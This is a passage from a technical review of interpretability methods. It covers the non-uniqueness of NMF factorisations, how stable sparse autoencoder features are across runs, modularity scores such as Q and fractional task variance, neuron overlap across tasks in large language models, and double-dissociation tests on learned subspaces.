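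Sufficient scattering is not enough once a factorisation is only approximate. Barbarino, Gillis and Saha (2025) explain in *Robustness of Minimum-Volume Nonnegative Matrix Factorization under an Expanded Sufficiently Scattered Condition* that, however small the noise, there are matrices for which the minimum-volume components are far from the true ones. They prove that the method works if the inputs spread further towards the corners, but the amount of noise their proof allows falls quickly as the number of components grows, and is also smaller when the components are nearly linearly dependent.

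### Whether network activations meet the conditions

In *Low-Rank Matrix Factorizations with Volume-based Constraints and Regularizations*, Vu Thanh (2024) considers it unlikely that both tables will be sufficiently scattered in practice. Typically the amounts have enough zeros but the components do not. This judgement comes from fields such as satellite imaging, but networks probably have a similar problem.

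Rectified layers produce exact zeros, which rule out many alternative factorisations because non-negative components can't cancel each other out. Layers with smoother activation functions rarely do.

Pure inputs are hard to find in ordinary data because a photograph or a sentence usually involves many components at once. But an interpretability researcher, unlike a chemist with a fixed sample, can often make new inputs. For the toy layer, a drawing with one horizontal stroke is a pure input. Nobody can be sure in advance which inputs are pure for a trained network, but varying one property at a time should narrow down the possible components.

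The requirement about units is the most awkward one for measuring modularity, because it makes NMF least informative about the layers whose organisation is most in doubt. The layer must have units that take part in one component but not in others, so NMF is most likely to have a unique answer when the units are already specialised. If every unit takes part in every component, as in the mixed toy layer, many sets of components fit.

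Semi-NMF, which the recent work on language models uses, restricts the signs in only one table. Vu Thanh explains that such a factorisation is never unique without some further rule. Semi-NMF can rebuild even [[2, 0], [0, 2]] from the components (3, −1) and (−1, 3), using 0.75 of one and 0.25 of the other on each input. The sparsity step that Shafran and colleagues added probably excludes most alternatives, because mixing two sparse components usually gives a less sparse one, but this does not prove that only one solution remains.

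Most factorisations of real activations are far from exact. Bağcı and colleagues' semi-NMF left 43% of the variance unexplained, so we can infer little about components like theirs from theorems that assume an exact factorisation or a small amount of noise.

### Local optima and splitting

Two NMF runs can also disagree when the best factorisation is unique, because a run can stop at a local optimum, a solution that is worse than the best one but that no small change improves.

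Comparing the errors of two runs helps to tell whether a run missed the best solution or the matrix has several equally good factorisations. If the errors differ, at least one run missed the best solution, and the researcher can discard the worse one. If the errors are the same but the components differ, the matrix does not determine the components, and more computing time will not help. With real data the errors are usually close but not identical, and it can be hard to tell which case a difference of 0.1% indicates.

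Small adjustments to a solution can miss alternative factorisations. In Gillis and Rajkó's example without the fifth unit, every exact factorisation close to the original contains the original first component. The factorisation that replaces that component is farther away, and an algorithm would probably find it only from a different starting point.

Changing *k* produces a third kind of disagreement, which would occur even if every run found a unique best solution. With one component, the unique best fit to [[2, 1], [1, 2]] is (1, 1). With two components, (1, 1) cannot appear in any exact NMF, because its second unit has a share of 1/2, which lies strictly between that unit's shares in the two inputs, 1/3 and 2/3. Two patterns that each favour one unit replace the shared pattern. In SVD, by contrast, the first component stays the same however many others follow it.

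Whether a factorisation is unique can depend on *k*. The matrix [[2, 0], [0, 2]] has a unique factorisation with two components, but with one component, the vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) all reach the best possible VAF of 50%.

Shafran and colleagues found splitting in language models, where components for single days merged into broader ones as *k* fell. SAE features also split, and sometimes a general feature then fails to activate on a case that has its own feature. In a large SAE, for example, the feature for words that start with L may not activate on "lion" if there is a separate feature for "lion". Someone comparing two networks at different values of *k* could mistake a difference in the level of detail for a difference in organisation.

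### What stays the same

A matrix's singular values and PCA spectrum do not change between runs, and neither does anything calculated from the spectrum, such as the participation ratio. The individual directions are also fixed, apart from their sign, unless two of them carry equal variance. In that case, any two perpendicular directions in the same plane are equally valid. Without centring, SVD gives unique directions for [[2, 1], [1, 2]], but NMF does not give unique components. The reverse is true for [[2, 0], [0, 2]].

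This uniqueness comes from the method's rules. The SVD directions for [[2, 1], [1, 2]] are (1, 1) and (1, −1) because SVD requires perpendicular directions. Being unique does not make them better candidates for the network's working parts.

The best possible VAF with *k* NMF components is also well defined, although a single run may not reach it. A run gives a lower bound, and SVD with the same number of components gives an upper bound. If an NMF run reaches 91% and SVD reaches 92%, further restarts can gain at most one percentage point. If SVD reaches 99%, the NMF run's 91% could be due to the non-negativity condition or to a poor run. Single runs can therefore overestimate the number of components needed to reach a VAF threshold.

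All exact factorisations of a matrix have the same reconstruction WH by definition, so a reconstruction test gives the same result for each. The test is therefore robust, but it can't help a researcher choose between the factorisations. When *k* equals the rank, the components of every exact factorisation also span the same subspace.

Removing a single component has different effects in the two factorisations. If we remove (1, 0) from the first factorisation of [[2, 1], [1, 2]], the activations become (0, 1) and (0, 2), so one unit is inactive on both inputs. If we remove (2, 1) from the second, they become (0, 0) and (1, 2), so one input produces no activity and the other is unaffected. In an experiment, disabling a component would therefore selectively damage the response to one input with the second factorisation but not with the first.

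### Restarts, matching and stability scores

The usual check is to repeat the factorisation from different random starts and see whether the same components return. Agreement between runs is weaker evidence of a unique solution than disagreement is of a problem. Gillis and Rajkó note that restarts can detect non-uniqueness but generally can't map all the possible solutions. Methods that find all of them work only for up to about four components. The starting points also have to differ. An algorithm that always begins from the SVD, as *FACE* does, will return identical components every time, even if others fit equally well.

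Components have no natural order, so the researcher must first match those from one run with those from another. Most studies measure similarity by the cosine of the angle between two components, which ignores scale. The Hungarian algorithm finds the one-to-one matching with the highest total similarity. A simpler method matches each component to its nearest neighbour in the other run, so several components can share a partner. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports both the average similarity to the nearest neighbour and the fraction of features whose nearest neighbour has a similarity above 0.7.

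The cosine similarity threshold of 0.7 is common for SAEs but would be too lenient for NMF. The similarity between (1, 0) and (2, 1) is 0.89, so the two factorisations of [[2, 1], [1, 2]] would count as a perfect match despite their opposite implications for modularity. The problem persists in large layers because non-negative components can't point in opposite directions. Two unrelated components with entries spread evenly between 0 and 1 have a similarity of about 0.75 in a large layer. A fair threshold for NMF must be based on the similarity of unrelated components with the same proportion of zeros.

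Stability can also help to choose *k*. A method called NMFk, which Nebgen, Vangara and colleagues (2020), in *A Neural Network for Determination of Latent Dimensionality in Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*, describe and extend, adds small random changes to the matrix many times and factorises each version. It then sorts the components from all the runs into *k* clusters, with one component from each run in every cluster. The silhouette score of a component is

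(*b* − *a*) / max(*a*, *b*)

where *a* is its average distance from the others in its cluster and *b* is its average distance from the nearest other cluster. A score near 1 means that the component returns in almost the same form each time.

When *k* is too low, the components are stable but fit the data badly, whereas a *k* that is too high gives a good fit but components that vary from run to run. Nebgen and colleagues trained a small network on 58,660 artificial matrices to choose a value that does well on both. The network picked the right *k* more than 95% of the time on matrices it had not seen. However, they built those matrices from components that mostly had little overlap, because NMF can't separate components that are too similar. The success rate could be much lower for a layer whose components share many units.

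Stability alone is a poor guide to the number of components because factorisations with fewer components tend to be more stable. For [[2, 1], [1, 2]], the factorisation with one component is perfectly stable and the one with two is not, so choosing by stability alone would give one component and lose the difference between the inputs.

### How much sparse autoencoders vary between runs

The most thorough measurements of run-to-run variation in language models are of SAEs. The large number of features in an SAE adds another source of ambiguity. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) explains that many sets of features can produce the same reconstruction, even when each input uses only a few of them.

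Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random seed for the starting weights. An SAE's encoder calculates how much of each feature to use, and its decoder holds the feature directions. Paulo and Belrose counted a feature as shared if the Hungarian algorithm matched it to the same feature in the other SAE when comparing encoders and when comparing decoders, with a similarity of at least 0.7 each time. The share was 42% for SAEs with 32,768 features on a layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model, and 30% for SAEs with about 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B.

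Adding more runs reduced the share of unmatched features only slowly. With nine SAEs trained on the Pythia layer, about 35% of the features in any one of them still appeared in none of the other eight. Overlap increased with longer training, but decreased when the SAEs had more features in total or more active features per input.

Paulo and Belrose attribute the variation to local optima. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) provide evidence in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* that some of it is closer to true non-uniqueness. They trained 96 SAEs with different seeds on one layer of GPT-2 and measured how often each feature from one SAE reappeared in the others. When they matched features by nearest neighbour using only the decoder, the average reappearance rate was about 75%. This is higher than Paulo and Belrose's figures partly because the criterion is looser and the SAEs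 are smaller, so the two studies don't contradict each other.

They called a feature stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%. The proportions depended heavily on the type of SAE:

| SAE type | Active features per input | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with a sparsity penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
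| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 49.9% | 11.8% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 90.2% | 60.2% | 3.8% |

A TopK SAE keeps a fixed number of the largest features for each input, while a JumpReLU SAE learns a separate activation threshold for each feature. The most stable type of SAE also fitted the data worst. But JumpReLU explained as much variance as the second TopK version with a third as many unstable features, so a good fit does not require that much instability. With longer training, the fraction of unstable features in the main TopK version fell, then levelled off at about 8%.

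The unstable features from different runs did not match individually, but they covered much the same subspace. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this in artificial data with 100 known features in 32 dimensions. Eighty features pointed in unrelated directions, and SAEs recovered them almost perfectly with every seed. The other 20 all lay in one plane, and their learned features reappeared only about a quarter of the time. SAEs could recover the plane, but many different sets of directions within it could describe the data.

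The same mechanism probably explains some of the instability in GPT-2, but this is harder to establish. The unstable features spread over an effective 59% to 65% of the layer's dimensions, and subspaces that large would overlap considerably by chance. Gerasimov and colleagues do not claim that the mechanism accounts for every unstable feature.

Removing unstable features, which changed from run to run, did much less damage to next-word prediction than removing stable ones, even when Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many to make up for how rarely they activate. *PhysSAE* (2026) reports a similar result for networks that solve physics equations. Matched features from different SAE runs had an average similarity of only about 0.35, but a measure of how localised the causal effects were stayed stable across separately trained networks.

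An accurate description of a feature doesn't show that the feature will reappear in another SAE, so that needs a separate check. One of Paulo and Belrose's features responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its description predicted its activity well, scoring 0.865 out of 1, but the feature it was matched with in the second SAE had a similarity of only 0.10 and responded to something else. Gerasimov and colleagues also trained SAEs on an untrained GPT-2 with random weights. Automatic descriptions of those features could still score highly, but very few of the features reappeared with a new seed.

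## How modularity is measured

A factorisation can't establish whether a network has modules, because one matrix often has several equally good sets of components and a component need not have a function of its own. To measure modularity, researchers usually start with the units and ask which belong together. More recently, researchers have looked for subspaces that they can disable one at a time.

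### Scoring the similarity of units

Lange and colleagues score the similarity of every pair of units in a layer, group similar units into clusters, and then calculate how distinct the clusters are.

The measured modularity depends on how similarity between units is defined. Upstream measures compare how two units respond to the inputs. One is the absolute covariance of their activations, which is high if the activations tend to rise and fall together or if one tends to rise when the other falls. Another compares how each unit responds to a small change in each input pixel.

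Downstream measures compare how two units affect the rest of the network. One compares how a small change in each unit would alter the network's outputs. Another uses the second derivative of the error with respect to the two units' activations, which is large if the effect of changing one unit depends on how active the other is.

All four measures give larger values to units whose activity or influence is on a larger scale. To remove this effect, Lange and colleagues also use a normalised version of each, which makes eight measures in total. If Sᵢⱼ is the similarity of units *i* and *j*, the normalised similarity is

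Sᵢⱼ / √(SᵢᵢSⱼⱼ)

For covariance, this gives the absolute correlation between the two units.

### The modularity score Q

The score itself comes from network science, where Michelle Girvan and Mark Newman introduced it to find communities in networks such as groups of friends. Lange and colleagues delete each unit's similarity to itself and divide the remaining similarities by their total, which gives a table Ã whose entries add up to 1. A second table, P, has one row per unit and one column per cluster, with a 1 wherever a unit belongs to a cluster. The score is

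Q = Tr(PᵀÃP) − Tr(PᵀÃ11ᵀÃP)

where Tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix and **1** is a column of ones. The same formula is easier to read as a sum over clusters:

Q = Σ (*w* − *d*²)

Here *w* is the share of all similarity that lies between units inside the cluster, and *d* is *w* plus half the share that lies between the cluster's units and units outside it. If similarity were spread at random, in proportion to each unit's total, we would expect a share of *d*² to fall inside the cluster. Q is therefore the share of similarity inside clusters beyond what we would expect by chance.

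In the toy layer that counts strokes, the first two units compute 2*h* and *h*, and the third computes 3*v*. On the four drawings, *h* and *v* are uncorrelated, so the only similar pair is units 1 and 2, with a correlation of 1. If those two form one cluster and unit 3 another, all the similarity lies inside the first cluster, so the score is Q = 1 − 1² = 0, and no other division scores higher.

Adding an exact copy of unit 3 gives the layer two perfectly similar pairs, each with half of the total similarity, so Q = 2 × (0.5 − 0.5²) = 0.5. The layer has the same information as before, but it now looks modular because its vertical-stroke unit has been duplicated. Also adding unit 4, which computes *h* + *v* and so resembles all the others, lowers the best possible Q to about 0.22.

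The highest possible score also depends on the number of clusters. With *k* clusters of equal size and no similarity between them, Q is 1 − 1/*k*, or 0.5 for two clusters and 0.8 for five. A layer with five modules can therefore score higher than one with two even if both are perfectly divided.

Finding the division with the highest Q is intractable for large layers, so Lange and colleagues use an approximation. It repeatedly splits the units into clusters wherever a split raises Q, then moves single units between clusters at random, mostly keeping moves that raise Q. The number of clusters does not have to be set in advance, and it rarely exceeded six in layers of 64 units.

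#### What raised the score

Lange and colleagues wrote down four predictions before they trained their digit-recognition networks, and all four were at least partly wrong. Dropout, which they expected to lower Q by spreading each function over many units, raised it more than anything else they tried. It created near-copies of units, which raised Q as the copy of unit 3 does in the toy layer. The number of clusters hardly changed.

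A penalty on squared weights also raised Q, although it was expected to make no difference because it does not favour any particular set of axes. A penalty on absolute weights was expected to produce separate groups of units by removing connections, but it had only a weak effect.

They also doubt that the chance term suits neural networks. It was designed for random links between the members of a network, and nobody knows how much similarity between two groups of units we should expect by chance.

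#### Upstream and downstream groups

The fourth prediction was that all eight measures would give similar groups, but the upstream and downstream measures mostly agreed only among themselves. Since the comparison always used the same layer of the same network, the disagreement must come from the definition of similarity.

Lange and colleagues repeated the analysis on 500 untrained networks to find out how much of this pattern comes from learning. The downstream measures agreed with one another about as much as in trained networks, so their agreement is weak evidence of what a network has learned. The upstream measures agreed with one another only after training. Training narrowed the gap between the two kinds of measure only slightly.

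### Clustering weights and clustering activity

The same algorithms can work on the weights that connect units. Structural modules are groups of units with strong connections inside the group and weak ones to the rest of the network, whereas functional modules are groups that act together or serve the same function. The two may not coincide. Lange and colleagues cite experiments by Gabriel Béna and Dan Goodman in which even extremely sparse connections between two parts of a network did not guarantee that the parts had separate functions.

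Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle (2025), in *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules*, compared the two kinds of grouping directly. They trained small networks to move through grids, for example to reach a goal while avoiding moving obstacles. They gave each unit a position in space and penalised strong connections between distant units, which encouraged local groups to form.

They then built two graphs of each network. In the first, the links were weights, which exist only between neighbouring layers. In the second, the links were correlations between activations, which can connect any two units. They divided each graph into clusters by maximising Q and compared the two divisions using the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 when the divisions are identical and around 0 when they agree no more than expected by chance.

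Standard clustering of the weight graph often separated modules from their own inputs, because an input feature usually connects to many units in the next layer. Soligo and colleagues therefore merged neighbouring clusters whenever this increased the sum of two scores. The adjusted Rand index measures agreement with the activity clusters, and isolation is the share of a module's weights that stay inside it. Merging raised average isolation by 16.8% and agreement with the activity clusters by 33.7%.

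The procedure selects merges partly for that agreement, so the improvement is not independent evidence that structure follows function. The researchers got better evidence by changing weights in the modules they had found and observing how the network's behaviour changed. The results supported their interpretation that separate modules handled movement along different axes. The penalty on distant connections made these modules much clearer, so the result does not show that ordinary training would produce them. The penalty also moderately reduced the networks' success rate.

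Activity and weights may also become modular at different times. In *Emergence of Functionally Differentiated Structures via Mutual Information Optimization*, Tomoda, Tsuda and Yamaguti (2025) trained recurrent networks on two tasks, including remembering two independent bits. Training also minimised the mutual information between two groups of units, which measures how much the activity of one group reveals about the other. The networks developed clear modules in their activity correlations but only moderate ones in their weights, and the modules in activity appeared earlier.

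Tomoda and colleagues suggest that separation of function probably drives the reorganisation of the weights. The order of events is weak evidence for this, because their training objective acted directly on the separation of activity. A network trained without this pressure might develop differently. Even so, clustering the weights could miss modules that are already visible in the activity.

### Fractional task variance

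When a network performs several tasks, a researcher can also ask how specialised each unit is. Guangyu Robert Yang and colleagues introduced a measure for this in 2019, in a study of recurrent networks that had each learned many tasks. The fractional task variance (FTV) of unit *i* for tasks A and B is

FTVᵢ(A, B) = (Var_A − Var_B) / (Var_A + Var_B)

where Var_A is the variance of the unit's activity across trials of task A, and Var_B is the same for task B. The result is 1 if the unit varies only during task A, −1 if it varies only during task B, and 0 if it varies equally in both. A unit with three times as much variance in task A as in task B has an FTV of 0.5.

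Saha and colleagues trained networks of 256 recurrent units on 11 such tasks and compared two of the tasks. In one, the network had to respond in the direction opposite to a stimulus, and in the other it had to report which of two stimuli was stronger. They used two activation functions, softplus (a smooth version of the rectifier) and tanh (which can be negative and levels off at −1 and 1).

In the softplus networks, the average absolute FTV was 0.74, and 74% of the units counted as specialised, meaning their FTV was above 0.5 or below −0.5. Most units were near one end of the scale or the other. In the tanh networks, the average absolute FTV was 0.39, 30% of the units were specialised, and most values were spread around zero. Yang and colleagues had found the same difference and concluded that tanh networks lack the clear groups of units found in softplus networks.

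FTV ignores the absolute size of the variance, so a unit whose activity barely changes in either task can score as high as one that changes a great deal. As with other variance measures, a researcher still has to disable the supposedly specialised units to find out whether the network needs them for only one task.

### Neuron overlap in language models

*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, August 2026) is the largest test of unit-level modularity in language models. It covers six models with between 24 billion and 123 billion parameters, and 46 tasks in four domains: eight in language, 20 in formal reasoning, nine in physical reasoning and nine in social reasoning. The researchers chose these domains because different networks in the human brain support them, although neuroscientists have not tested many of the individual tasks in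 people.

#### How the study chose the neurons

Each task consists of pairs of nearly identical problems with different answers. For example, "The keys on the table" needs "are" as its next word, while "The key on the table" needs "is". Han and colleagues gave every neuron in the models' MLP layers an attribution score:

attribution = (activation on the original − activation on the alternative) × gradient

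The gradient measures how much a small change in the neuron's activation would shift the model's preference between the two answers. A neuron needs both factors to score well, so one that responds differently to "key" and "keys" but has no influence on the verb gets a score close to zero. The score therefore combines upstream and downstream information, which Lange and colleagues kept separate. It is a linear estimate of the effect of replacing the activation, so the researchers don't have to test every neuron separately.

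One study kept the top 0.1% of neurons for each task (1,311 to 2,523 neurons, depending on the model). It measured the overlap between two tasks with the Jaccard index, which is the number of neurons kept for both tasks divided by the number kept for at least one.

#### Overlap and ablation

The average overlap was 12.9% for tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains, and the difference was significant in every model. Clustering the tasks by their overlap came close to recovering the four domains, with an adjusted Rand index of 0.78.

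An overlap of 12.9% is still fairly low. It means two tasks in the same domain share roughly 23% of their top neurons, so a domain corresponds to a family of partly overlapping sets of neurons rather than one fixed set. The 3.0% overlap between domains is well above the 0.05% that randomly chosen neurons would give. Some of that excess must arise because important neurons are concentrated in the middle and later layers, which makes any two lists more likely to overlap.

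Overlap within domains was 5.4 times as high as overlap between them for the top 0.05% of neurons, but only 1.4 times as high for the top 5%. Han and colleagues conclude that specialisation is concentrated in the most important neurons. Part of the decline in this ratio occurs because larger sets drawn from the same neurons inevitably overlap more.

To test whether these neurons mattered, they took the top neurons for one task and disturbed them while the model performed another. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points if the second task was in the same domain and by 2.5 points if it was not. The language neurons were the most selective. Disturbing them lowered accuracy by 20.4 points on other language tasks and by less than half a point on tasks in other domains. The evidence was weakest for social reasoning, where accuracy fell by 7.9 points within the domain and 2.0 points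 outside it, a difference that was not statistically significant.

These figures come from replacing the activations with those from the alternative version of the problem, which pushes the model towards the wrong answer. Setting the neurons to zero or to their average value is closer to disabling them, and it reduced accuracy much less. In the model that Han and colleagues tested all three ways, accuracy on formal reasoning fell by 32.9 points with replacement, 8.0 with the average value and 6.2 with zero. For physical reasoning, the drops were 14.9, 1.8 and 3.7 points, in the same order. Effects were still larger within a domain than across domains, but the model could do most of its reasoning without the selected neurons.

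#### Whether similar prompts explain the overlap

Tasks in the same domain tend to use similar words. Physical problems mention objects and materials, and social ones mention people and feelings, so neurons might overlap because the prompts are about similar things. Han and colleagues tested this by clustering the tasks according to the similarity of their prompts, measured in four ways:

| Basis for clustering the tasks | Agreement with the four domains (adjusted Rand index) |
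|---|---|
| Neuron overlap | 0.78 |
| Sentence embeddings | 0.39 |
| Averaged word embeddings | 0.36 |
| Weighted word counts | 0.12 |
| A tested model's own token embeddings | 0.04 |

They also used regression to predict the neuron overlap of each pair of tasks from the similarity of the prompts and whether the tasks shared a domain. Sharing a domain predicted higher overlap even after accounting for prompt similarity, whichever similarity measure they used. The effect was between 0.38 and 0.47 standard deviations for three of the measures but only 0.14 for sentence embeddings, the measure best suited to capturing a whole prompt's meaning. Similar meaning therefore seems to explain a good part of the overlap, but not all.

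A second control used GPT-2 small, which can do the language tasks but fails nearly all the reasoning ones. Overlap was 2.7 times as high within domains as between them, a weaker contrast than in any of the large models, and most of this contrast disappeared when Han and colleagues left out the language tasks. They infer that the modules depend on a model's ability to solve the problems. The inference is reasonable, but GPT-2 usually ranked the same answer higher for both versions of a reasoning problem. Attribution patching identifies neurons that distinguish the two versions, so there was little for it to detect in GPT-2, whatever the cause of the overlap in larger models.

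Neither control fully accounts for answer format. The attribution scores come from the last position before the answer, and many formal tasks require a number, while most physical tasks require a choice between two words. Some of the shared neurons may therefore help produce a type of answer. Format can't fully explain the sharing, though, because the formal tasks also include answers in spelled-out words and in logical notation.

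### Subspaces instead of units

All the methods so far assign functions to units, so they would miss modules in the mixed version of the toy layer, where every unit responds to both kinds of stroke but separate directions carry *h* and *v*. Saha and colleagues look for modules at three levels, which differ in how much they allow the layer's activity to be transformed before it is divided up.

They multiply the activations by a square matrix T and split the resulting numbers into three blocks. One block is for function A, one is for function B, and the last holds whatever remains. Some tiny layers with two units show what each level can separate:

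| Level | What T can do | Example of a layer it can separate |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation | Reorder the units | *h* and *v* |
| Rotation | Turn the activity without changing lengths or angles | *h* + *v* and *h* − *v* |
| General linear map | Stretch and skew the activity as well | *h* + *v* and 2*h* + *v* |

In the second layer, the patterns for the two strokes are (1, 1) and (1, −1). They are perpendicular, so rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives each stroke its own axis. In the third layer, the patterns are (1, 2) and (1, 1). These are far from perpendicular, pointing in nearly the same direction, so no rotation can put them on separate axes. A general linear map can still separate them, because the second unit minus the first is *h*, and twice the first unit minus the second is *v*.

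Each level includes the ones above it in the table, so the first level that succeeds shows how the functions are arranged. If a permutation works, the functions use different units. If only a rotation works, they use perpendicular subspaces that are not aligned with the units. If only a general linear map works, the subspaces are neither aligned with the units nor perpendicular to each other.

For the recurrent networks, Saha and colleagues trained T so that a linear readout could produce the right answers to task A from the first block and to task B from the second. This ensures that each block contains enough information for its task, but not that the network uses that information. To test whether it does, they ran the network on new trials and disabled one block at a time. At every time step, they applied T, set the block to zero, converted the result back to ordinary activations and let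 the network continue.

### Double dissociation

If disabling a block harms performance on task A but not task B, the block might be specific to task A, or task A might just be harder and so more sensitive to any damage. Neuropsychologists, who face the same problem with brain injuries, look for a double dissociation, in which damage to one part of the brain impairs one function and spares another, while damage to a different part does the reverse. A difference in difficulty can't explain both results.

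Saha and colleagues measure this with a double dissociation index (DDI):

DDI = max( min(Δ₁ˢᵉˡ, Δ₂ˢᵉˡ) − max(Δ₁ᶜᵒˡ, Δ₂ᶜᵒˡ), 0 )

The selective drop Δˢᵉˡ is the loss of accuracy on a task when its own block is disabled, and the collateral drop Δᶜᵒˡ is the loss when the other task's block is disabled. The index is the smaller of the two selective drops minus the larger of the two collateral drops, so one strong effect can't make up for a weak one. Negative results count as zero.

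One of their experiments provides a worked example. Ten tanh networks each received noisy information about motion and colour, along with a signal that specified which of the two to report. Average accuracy was as follows:

| Disabled block | Motion accuracy | Colour accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.2% | 87.2% |
| Motion | 50.8% | 83.6% |
| Colour | 84.6% | 55.8% |
| Remainder | 72.4% | 72.0% |

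The selective drops are 36.4 points for motion and 31.4 for colour, and the collateral drops are 2.6 and 3.6. The index for these averages is 0.314 − 0.036, or about 0.28.

That DDI is higher than it looks, because the best we could expect here is about 0.37. Each answer is a choice between two options, so a network that guesses is right half the time, and removing a block lowers accuracy by only 37 points even if it reduces the network to guessing. Other tasks have different ceilings, so DDI values from different experiments are not directly comparable.

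Disabling everything outside the two blocks (last row) lowered performance on both tasks by about 15 points, so the network also relies on activity that the tasks share or that duplicates what is in the blocks.

### Results in recurrent networks

Saha and colleagues applied the same test to the two tasks they had used for FTV: responding in the opposite direction and choosing the stronger stimulus. For the unit-level test, they used FTV to identify the most specialised units and then disabled them.

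In the tanh networks, this gave a DDI of 0.00, because disabling the chosen units impaired the other task as much as the targeted one. Searching for a better set of units by permutation raised the DDI only to 0.08. Rotation raised it to 0.37, and a general linear map raised it to 0.47. The networks that had seemed to lack modules therefore do have separable subspaces for these two tasks, as Driscoll and colleagues had suspected.

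In the softplus networks, every level gave a clear double dissociation, with DDIs from 0.59 for selected units to 0.73 for rotation. The general linear map scored 0.70, although a general map can do anything a rotation can, so the best one must score at least as high as the rotation. Training did not find that map, so a low DDI can mean that the search failed.

In the motion and colour networks, only general linear maps separated the two functions. Selected units and rotations, which are less flexible, gave a DDI near zero for every block size from 2 to 50 dimensions. With general linear maps, the DDI stopped rising once each block had about 15 to 20 of the network's 256 dimensions.

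The same networks hold information that they do not depend on. Using regression, Saha and colleagues found the single direction that best predicted the motion signal and the one that best predicted colour. These directions accounted for 77% and 76% of the variation in the two signals, yet removing either changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point. It would therefore be a mistake to assume that a network uses all the information it holds, and a reconstruction test guards against a similar mistake.

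### Vision and language models

Saha and colleagues also looked for subspaces in large pretrained networks. They tested whether similar inputs lie close together in each subspace, but did not disable anything in these networks.

The vision experiment separated the content of a picture from its style. Photographs were redrawn in the styles of paintings, and T was trained to place different renderings of the same scene close together in the content block, and different scenes in the same style close together in the style block. The test set combined 100 new scenes with 100 new styles. Separation was measured by finding each picture's 99 nearest neighbours in each block and counting how many shared its style or its content.

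In Swin-Base, an image classifier, a permutation barely separated style from content. A picture's neighbours in the style block shared its style only 1.1 times as often as its neighbours in the content block did. The ratio rose to 7.2 with a rotation and 16.1 with a general linear map. For content, the corresponding ratios were 1.02, 2.6 and 5.3. Most other image networks followed the same pattern, but in the ResNet family the ratios were close to 1 even with general linear maps.

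For language, they separated the grammar of a sentence from its meaning. In Pythia 410M, they tested how accurately the grammar and meaning blocks could each find a sentence with the same structure, then divided the grammar block's advantage by its accuracy. The result was 0.33 with a permutation, 0.85 with a rotation and 0.94 with a general linear map. The meaning block's advantage at finding a paraphrase was 0.16, 0.67 and 0.66 for the same three maps, so a rotation worked as well as a general map for finding paraphrases.

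These results show that content and style, or grammar and meaning, are separable in the activations, but not that the networks use them separately, because nobody disabled a block and checked what the network could no longer do. The motion and colour directions give reason for caution, since they also carried a great deal of information that the network did not need. Saha and colleagues acknowledge this gap and propose testing whether removing the content block harms object recognition but not texture judgements.

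### Could the map create the separation?

A general linear map for a layer of 256 units has 65,536 free parameters. With that many, training might find two blocks that pass the test in almost any network, and the DDI would then measure the flexibility of the method.

If a layer feeds two outputs directly, and each output is a different weighted sum of the units, we can always use those two sums as the first two coordinates of T. Setting one coordinate to zero then removes one output and leaves the other unchanged, whatever the network has learned. The recurrent experiments avoid this problem because both tasks use the same output units and the disabled activity also affects later time steps.

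Saha and colleagues tested the objection with control maps. For each of the ten motion and colour networks, they tried 100 maps that stretched the activity by the same amounts as the learned map but in random directions. They also trained new maps after shuffling the correct answers. The average DDI was 0.26 for the learned maps, 0.001 for the random-direction maps and 0.01 for those trained on shuffled answers. No control map reached the DDI of the learned map for the same network.

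They also tried pairs of tasks that should be hard to separate. In one pair, both tasks required choosing the stronger of two stimuli, but only one had a delay between the stimuli, so the task with the delay involved everything in the other. Another pair added a signal indicating which stimuli to ignore. Even with the most favourable settings, the highest DDI for these pairs was 0.05 in softplus networks and 0.002 in tanh networks.

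The image experiments had similar controls. Maps trained on shuffled content and style labels gave ratios close to 1. Saha and colleagues also tried to separate the exact content of a handwritten digit from its category, which should be impossible because the content determines the category. The method failed to do this, but it did separate content from style on the same images.

These controls make it very unlikely that flexibility alone produces the double dissociations, but some smaller doubts remain. During training, Saha and colleagues repeatedly checked a rough version of the DDI and kept the map that scored best. This could make the reported values somewhat too high, even though the final test used new trials. Some of the maps for the image networks stretched certain directions about 10,000 times as much as others. Such a map can turn a very small difference in activity into a separate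 block, though the separation also appeared with maps that stretched directions much more evenly.

The controls also do not identify what a block does. In the experiment with 11 tasks, a separate input specifies which task the network should perform. Disabling a block might remove that information but leave the computation for the task intact. This would produce the same double dissociation as removing the computation. Examining the network's errors could help distinguish the two cases, since a network that had lost only the task information might give the correct response to a different task.

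### What a component count cannot show

A double dissociation depends on how the rest of the network uses a layer's activity, so two networks with the same activation matrix can differ completely in modularity.

Suppose two networks both contain the original toy layer. The first outputs the number of horizontal strokes and the number of vertical strokes. The second outputs the total number of strokes and whether that total is more than two. Given the same drawings, the layer produces the same activation matrix in both networks, with the same rank, participation ratio and NMF components.

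In the first network, removing the direction that carries *h* destroys only the horizontal count, and removing the direction that carries *v* destroys only the vertical one. In the second, both answers depend on the sum *h* + *v*, so removing the sum destroys both, and any change that preserves it harms neither. The first network therefore has a double dissociation and the second can't have one, even though any index of dimensionality would be the same for both.

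A double dissociation has a narrower scope than a component count because it concerns only two functions, chosen by the researcher. Saha and colleagues tested three of the 55 possible pairs of their 11 tasks. In their tanh networks, two unrelated tasks used separable subspaces, but the tasks within each of the other two pairs share much of their computation and could not be separated. A network can therefore be modular for one pair of functions and not for another, so a single score for the whole network would hide much of its organisation.

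## Few components as a sign of impaired control in human movement

Researchers who study human movement apply NMF to muscle activity, and many interpret a low component count as a sign that the nervous system has lost some control over the muscles. They can also compare the count with clinical measures of how well a person moves.

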